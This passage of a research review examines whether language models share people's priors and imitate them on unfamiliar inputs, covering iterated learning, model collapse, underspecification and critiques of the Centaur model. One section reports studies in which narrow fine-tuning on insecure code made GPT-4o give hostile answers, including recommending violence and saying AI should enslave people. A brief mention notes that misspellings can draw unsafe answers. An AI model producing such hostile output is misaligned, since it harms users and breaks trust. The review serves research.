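The closest comparison with people is in *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025). The study used an invented language for 27 pictures, which varied in the shape, colour and number of their objects. At first the words were random strings such as "watopo", unrelated to what the pictures looked like. Learners studied 15 words and then played a game in pairs, in which one player named a picture and the other had to pick it out from four. There were 15 pairs of people, 15 simulated pairs in which both players were a Llama 3 model with 70 billion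 weights, and 15 pairs of a person and the model.

All three kinds of pair learned to communicate. Pairs of people chose the right picture 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the fourth. Mixed pairs reached 66%. The experimenters had told the 15 people in the mixed pairs that their partner was human, and nine of them believed it.

The models' words, however, were longer and less varied than people's. In a final test on all 27 pictures, 84% of people's words were distinct, compared with 62% of the models'. Pairs of a person and a model produced languages closer to those of people on both measures, so the model seems to have adapted to the person more than the person adapted to the model.

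These differences may not come from priors. The model had the whole vocabulary in its prompt and could look up a word while studying, whereas people had to remember it. After studying, people reproduced 10% of the words exactly, compared with 45% for the model. The model also always gave its most probable word, which made it a maximizer by design. The same two partners played throughout, so these were not chains of generations.

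People also come to use one word for several meanings, as the models did with pictures. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith, in which people passed on words for 27 meanings. Within ten generations, the 27 words had shrunk to between two and five. When the experimenters removed duplicate words from what each new person learned, about 0.59 distinct words per meaning survived, compared with 0.14 without this step. A language that only has to be easy to learn tends to lose its distinctions, whether people or models learn it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues were surprised that the models lost distinctions even in a game that rewarded being understood. They suggest that the prompt may not have stressed success enough, or that the wrong pictures were too easy to rule out.

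### Passing text on through training

In all the chains above, the weights stayed fixed and the model learned from its prompt. A chain can also use training, where each model is trained on text the previous one wrote. The result then depends on the model's inductive bias during training and on what it already knew when the chain began.

The chains of small networks that learned quantity words worked this way. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* reports that they reliably arrived at monotone meanings only for some combinations of the number of examples per network and the length of training. For samplers with a correct likelihood, the amount of data would change how quickly a chain settles but not where it settles. The result therefore suggests that the networks were not samplers, unless some chains had not yet settled.

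Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, applied iterated learning to full language models. Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models. Guo and colleagues had a model write 50,000 passages, trained the next model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. Each generation started from the same pretrained model, either LLaMA-2 or Mistral with 7 billion weights, so only the text carried over, as in a chain of people who share a prior.

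The text became more regular. The share of regular forms among a set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. Rare verbs changed first, with "wrung" becoming "wringed" long before common forms like "went" were likely to change. Unusual sentence patterns also disappeared faster than common ones. The loss followed a curve that earlier researchers had found in people, with an R² of 0.94, though this comparison used published human data rather than a parallel experiment.

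Some of this regularity may come from how text was sampled from the models rather than from the models' priors. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words more likely, and excluded the least likely words. Suppose a model uses one of two verb forms 60% of the time, and each successor learns the proportions in its training text perfectly, with no bias toward regular or common forms. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds, initially 1.5 to 1, to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25 in each generation. The first successor therefore writes the common form 62% of the time, and the tenth writes it 98% of the time.

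A second result is harder to explain in this way. Guo and colleagues measured compositionality as how closely similarity in meaning went with similarity in sentence structure. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. At a temperature of 1, it also rose and fell, but more slowly. Randomly discarding 30% of the passages in each generation made no difference. When they instead discarded the 30% that another model judged least informative and coherent, compositionality was still 0.48 at the end. They see this filtering as equivalent to the need to be understood, which also kept the words distinct in chains of people.

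To vary the seed, Guo and colleagues started other chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Compositionality fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in these chains, ending close to the 0.31 of the chains that began with ordinary text. They consider this consistent with convergence to a prior. But compositionality in the ordinary-text chains had fallen from 0.38 to 0.31 over the last three generations, so those chains had not yet settled, and the two sets could still converge to different values.

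## What shared or different priors predict about imitation on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose an imitator of the students in the arousal task has seen only their responses to amounts between 30 and 70, and considers two accounts of how a student behaves. On the line account, the student extends the line y = 2.2x + 30 to new amounts. On the repeat account, the student gives the response for the nearest training amount. The imitator initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the line account and 0.8 to the repeat account.

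At the training amounts, the two accounts predict the same responses, so they make every observed response equally probable. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which here is 1 for every example:

odds after n examples = (0.2/0.8) × 1ⁿ = 0.25

The probability of the line account therefore stays at 0.2 even after a million examples, and the imitator still favours the account that predicts 184 for an amount of 100.

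Now suppose the imitator sees one student's response to an amount of 100, and it is 250, exactly on the line. If responses scatter around the predicted value with a standard deviation of 20 (and we ignore the top of the response scale), the likelihood ratio is

exp(−(250 − 250)²/(2 × 20²)) / exp(−(250 − 184)²/(2 × 20²)) = exp(66²/800) ≈ 232

The odds for the line account rise from 0.25 to about 58, a probability of 0.98. The imitator would have learned less from a response closer to the training range, because the accounts differ less there.

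| Amount | Line account | Repeat account | Likelihood ratio for a response on the line | Probability of the line account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 184 | 184 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 206 | 184 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 90 | 228 | 184 | 11 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 250 | 184 | 232 | 0.98 |

Even an imitator that initially gave the line account a one-in-a-million chance would favour it after three such responses. A wrong prior about people therefore takes little data to correct wherever someone collects their responses, but it can still cause errors on inputs that nobody thought to include.

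The argument holds only if the accounts agree exactly on familiar inputs. If their predictions differed there by half a unit, a million examples would shift the logarithm of the odds by about 1,000,000 × 0.5²/800, or 312, which would overwhelm almost any prior. So a very large dataset could in principle settle the question through tiny differences. But students might also habitually stop the bar half a unit short, and an imitator that did not allow for this could assign nearly all its probability to the wrong account.

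The calculation also covers only one student. Some students extrapolated and others did not, so an imitator of students in general needs responses from many of them to learn how common each kind is.

### The same limit in gradient descent

Neural networks don't usually store a probability for each account of a student, but gradient descent can run into the same limit. Suppose an imitator predicts

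f(x) = 30 + ax + b c(x)

where c(x) equals x between 30 and 70 and stays at 70 for larger amounts. Setting a = 2.2 and b = 0 gives the line account, and setting a = 0 and b = 2.2 gives the repeat account. Inside the training range the prediction is 30 + (a + b)x, so only the sum of the weights matters. Every error there also changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings a + b to 2.2 but never changes a − b, however many examples it uses.

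If both weights start at zero, they both end at 1.1, and the prediction at 100 is 217. Starting with a = 1 and b = 0 gives 232, while starting with a = 0 and b = 1 gives 202. All three imitators are perfect between 30 and 70.

Pretraining sets a language model's starting weights, so it can influence how the model extrapolates after fine-tuning. But this calculation does not depend on the answer the model would have given with the same examples in its prompt. A model might continue lines correctly from a prompt and still predict 202 after fine-tuning, if it uses different weights to process the examples in the prompt. So a match between its in-context prior and people's does not correct its training-time bias. Han and McClelland's language models, for example, generalized better from statements in the prompt than from fine-tuning on them.

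How a network generalizes also depends on what it is trained to predict. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe networks that learned to turn statements into questions. Given "The bird that can sing is hungry," a rule based on word order moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the bird that sing is hungry?", while a rule based on sentence structure moves "is". Early recurrent networks learned a word-order rule, but in later work, language models trained on the same data with a different, more realistic objective learned the structural rule.

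### Sharing people's expectations and predicting people

An imitator can agree with people on a new input for different reasons. It may share people's prior about the world, so its own best guess matches theirs. It may have a correct prior about people, such as expecting them to extrapolate curves in straight lines. Or its training data may include people's extrapolations, in which case the input is not really unfamiliar.

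The quadratic from the arousal task shows why these differ. At an amount of 99, students who extrapolated answered far above the correct response and close to a straight-line continuation.

| Imitator | Prediction at 99 |
|---|---|
| Has the true function and assumes people answer correctly | 10 |
| Shares people's preference for straight lines and gives its own guess | About 80 |
| Has the true function but expects people to use straight lines | About 80 |
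| Trained on these students' answers at 99 | 81 |

The two imitators that predict about 80 would give different predictions if they were shown the correct values for amounts above 70, which the students did not know. The one that gives its own guess would move towards 10 and stop matching the students, while the one with a correct expectation about people would stay near 80. Sharing people's prior is therefore enough to imitate them only when the imitator and the people have the same information.

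Most of the language model tests described so far measure the model's own expectations about the world. When researchers give a model a function in a prompt, the number game or a chain of lifespan predictions, they ask it for the answer rather than for a person's likely response. Tests of the function-learning version of ERMI also measure expectations about the world, since it learned from generated tasks and not from human answers. To measure a model's prior about people, a researcher would have to ask it for a person's response to an input for which it has seen no human responses. A test on new people in a familiar experiment mainly measures what the model learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

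### Equally good models that disagree

Machine-learning researchers have encountered the imitator's problem in many other settings. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models can still behave very differently on other data.

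Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of

β − 1/D

and the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day. But in the first case infections peak at about 0.4% of the population, and in the second at about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

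They found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different selection from these groups of near-duplicates. The models performed about as well as each other on British people, but their performance varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. A model's rank in one group only weakly predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135).

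D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. In one such case, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. More data of the same kind would reinforce that mistake. In an underspecified problem, the data fit several rules equally well, and something as arbitrary as the random starting weights can determine which one the network learns.

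This suggests training the same system several times from different random starts and comparing the results on unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues did this with image, language and medical models and found signs of underspecification in every application. Disagreement between the runs is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the runs can all make the same mistake. For example, any number of tanh networks would level off outside the range of the arousal data, and all of them would be wrong about students who continue the line.

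### Centaur on new people and new experiments

Centaur is the broadest attempt to imitate people in psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025). It is a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights, fine-tuned on about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Each prompt is a transcript of one person's session, and the training counts only errors in predicting that person's choices. Centaur's predictions can therefore draw on both its fine-tuning and the information about the person in the prompt.

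The table converts the reported scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual choices. Psychologists designed each cognitive model for the particular task.

| Test | Equal guessing | Llama | Cognitive model | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | Varies | 56% | 57% | 64% |
| Familiar task, new story | 50% | 53% | 54% | 60% |
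| Three options to choose from | 33% | 54% | 38% | 66% |
| Logical reasoning | 20% if there are five options | 15% | None | 19% |

These experiments differ in how new they were to Centaur. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, but Centaur had already been trained on many human choices in the same underlying task. The training data had no experiments with exactly three gambling options, but had some with two and some with more than three, so in that respect the test was closer to interpolation than extrapolation.

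Logical reasoning was less familiar, because Binz and colleagues deliberately left it out of the training data. Fine-tuning improved the predictions here too. But the questions came from a law school admission test. If they had five options, as is normal for that test, a model that gave each option the same probability would have scored 20%. Centaur may have improved on Llama mostly by being less confident, rather than by learning how people reason.

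Binz and colleagues also tested six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, and report that Centaur predicted people's behavior well in all of them. These experiments cover a wider range of new tasks than most studies of imitation, but the results do not show which of the model's priors were responsible for its accuracy.

### What happens when the task changes

Critics asked whether Centaur uses the task at all or just exploits patterns in people's choices. The difference matters for unfamiliar inputs, because a model that has learned only that people tend to repeat their choices will do well in any experiment where this is true but badly in a new one where it isn't.

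In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they reduced the prompt to a person's past choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, then changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks without instructions, and on two when given only the sequence of choices. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, although in their view it should have answered "J".

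This last test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because the prompt still contained the record of a person who pressed other keys as well. Anyone predicting that person's next choice would have good reason to conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction. A fairer test of how Centaur imitates a person who has read the instruction would leave out that record. Liu and Ding also acknowledge that Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it was not ignoring the context.

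Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments with eight smaller models trained on the same data. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When the instructions were minimal and phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" replaced the details of what people saw and were told, the models fell below chance. They did even worse when given only the past choices. On average, then, the models relied heavily on the content of the task.

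A model without useful information could still guess evenly and score at chance, so lost information alone doesn't explain a score below chance. The altered prompts were unlike anything in training, and the models were evidently overconfident on them. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much of the drop measures reliance on content.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The model's predictions hardly changed in a task where people pick the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, because the order carries no information. They did change in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. A model that had learned the structure of the two tasks would behave this way, although the evidence comes from only two experiments.

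### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a task. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines for 100 trials, and the better machine changes halfway through. If the person switches once, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong about only one of the 99 choices after the first, but it will never switch when it generates all the choices itself.

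When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game, it adapted to the change only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but adapted more when playing alone. The reference data came from a standard learning model rather than from people, so this is indirect evidence about how humanlike the models are, though people normally switch in such tasks.

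Namazova and colleagues also used a game in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted people's choices well but did not show this effect when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much like people in the same game. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Binz and colleagues compared estimates of how much people and Centaur valued information, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often each chose the better option.

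Any mismatch can get worse when the model generates a sequence of choices on its own. In ordinary prediction, it predicts each choice from earlier choices that a person made. When it predicts from its own earlier choices instead, an unusual one becomes part of the history, and the model may soon be continuing a sequence unlike any in its training data.

In the card-sorting test, which was new to Centaur, participants must work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A cognitive model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, but this comparison is less informative than Centaur's errors because the cognitive model was fitted to data from this test.

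Other criticisms concern explanation more than prediction. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic human limits and therefore behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning, yet reproduces the mixture of planning and habit that people show in one task. If people and the model produce the same behavior in different ways, their match on one task is a poor guide to whether they will match on new ones.

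Centaur's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply to these criticisms as of December 2026. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results but had received no answer when its article appeared. They have published a further test, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), for which they assembled a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur's predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against the view that Centaur only memorized its experiments, but it doesn't address how Centaur behaves when it acts alone.

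### Nearly tied at home and far apart elsewhere

The eight models in Oh and Gobet's main comparison had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. They gave people's choices a typical probability of 58% to 60% for new people in familiar experiments, and 36% to 45% in 18 new experiments. The experiments differ in difficulty, so the levels are not comparable, but the models were much further apart on the new ones.

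This resembles D'Amour and colleagues' results, except that the disagreement here was not arbitrary, because larger models did better. Oh and Gobet measured how much a tenfold increase in size reduced the average prediction error, expressed as a negative log-likelihood.

| Models | Familiar, before fine-tuning | Familiar, after | New, before fine-tuning | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
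| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning nearly removed larger models' advantage on familiar experiments but left most of it on new ones. A natural explanation is that all the models learned much the same thing from human choices about the experiments those choices covered, while their predictions elsewhere still depended on what each had learned in pretraining. Similarly, in the small gradient-descent example, the difference a − b persisted through training and determined the answer at 100.

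Fine-tuning was less useful on new experiments. On familiar experiments, all 14 fine-tuned models in the full study beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on new ones. That model was as large as the largest fine-tuned one, so the other 11 weren't necessarily worse than before fine-tuning. Still, the result means that choosing a better pretrained model could matter more than training on human choices from other experiments.

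### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far from the training data in ways its designers do not expect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They expected the model to learn to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave no such answers. Some of these answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave people.

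At least two accounts of the assistant fit all 6,000 training examples: it writes insecure code, or it is malicious in general. The examples alone therefore do not determine how the model will answer questions unrelated to code, such as one about boredom or an unhappy marriage. Betley and colleagues found that the broad effect disappeared when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The code was the same, but a helpful assistant would also have written it in response to that request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples explains the difference.

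A Bayesian reading fits this control well, but it does not fit every result. Misaligned answers became more common when the prompt required a code-like format. If the model had only inferred that the assistant was malicious, the format should not have mattered much, so similarity to the training examples evidently also mattered. The effect also appeared in a model that had not been trained as an assistant, so assistant training cannot be its only source.

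In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules for one of the fine-tuning tasks, but found no strong case in which the model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. So this generalization depended partly on the model's earlier state and was not easy to change through the details of training.

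This comes close to measuring a prior and using it to forecast behaviour under a shift. But internal activity is not itself a prior over hypotheses, and the forecast was about the model's later answers, not its agreement with people. The experiments by Betley and colleagues also had no human learners.

### Human-like priors from text, or local agreement

One reason to expect language models to agree broadly with people on unfamiliar inputs is that they are pretrained on human text, which records people's guesses, habits and mistakes on countless subjects. An input that is absent from fine-tuning may therefore be familiar from pretraining. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining changes a network's inductive biases, and they note that world knowledge interferes with both people's and language models' judgments of whether an argument is logically valid. Shared mistakes are better evidence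 of a shared prior than shared correct answers, because learners with many different priors can reach the right answer.

In the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, newer pretrained models predicted people's responses better than older ones did, but the further training that turns them into assistants made the predictions worse. Training to follow instructions worsened predictions by an average of 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, rising to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but their direction is what we should expect if the resemblance to people comes from text. The results also mean that the assistants most people use are not the best candidates for imitating people.

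The opposing view is that models and people agree most where the data leave little for a prior to decide. In Bazigaran and Sohn's study of the number game, for example, o1-mini differed from people most after a single example. An average over many familiar problems can hide such differences. Griffiths and colleagues themselves mention that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a language model to give unsafe answers, even though they barely change what a request means. If an imitator's output becomes training data for its successor, even a small mismatch could grow. Rare verb forms disappeared, for instance, when Guo and colleagues trained models on one another's text.

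The results on new experiments favour the first view on average and the second in particular cases. Larger pretrained models predict people better on tasks outside their fine-tuning data, but Centaur, one of the largest, failed at card sorting. An average gain across experiments helps in choosing between imitators, but it doesn't guarantee accurate imitation on any one unfamiliar input.

None of these studies measured a model's prior on one task and used it to predict the model's agreement with people on another. Zhu and Griffiths predicted only GPT-4's own judgments on the same causal problem. Yeung and Griffiths predicted people's judgments about one story from expectations measured with another, but the two stories had the same causal structure, so this was a modest step compared with using priors measured with bars on a screen to predict moral decisions.
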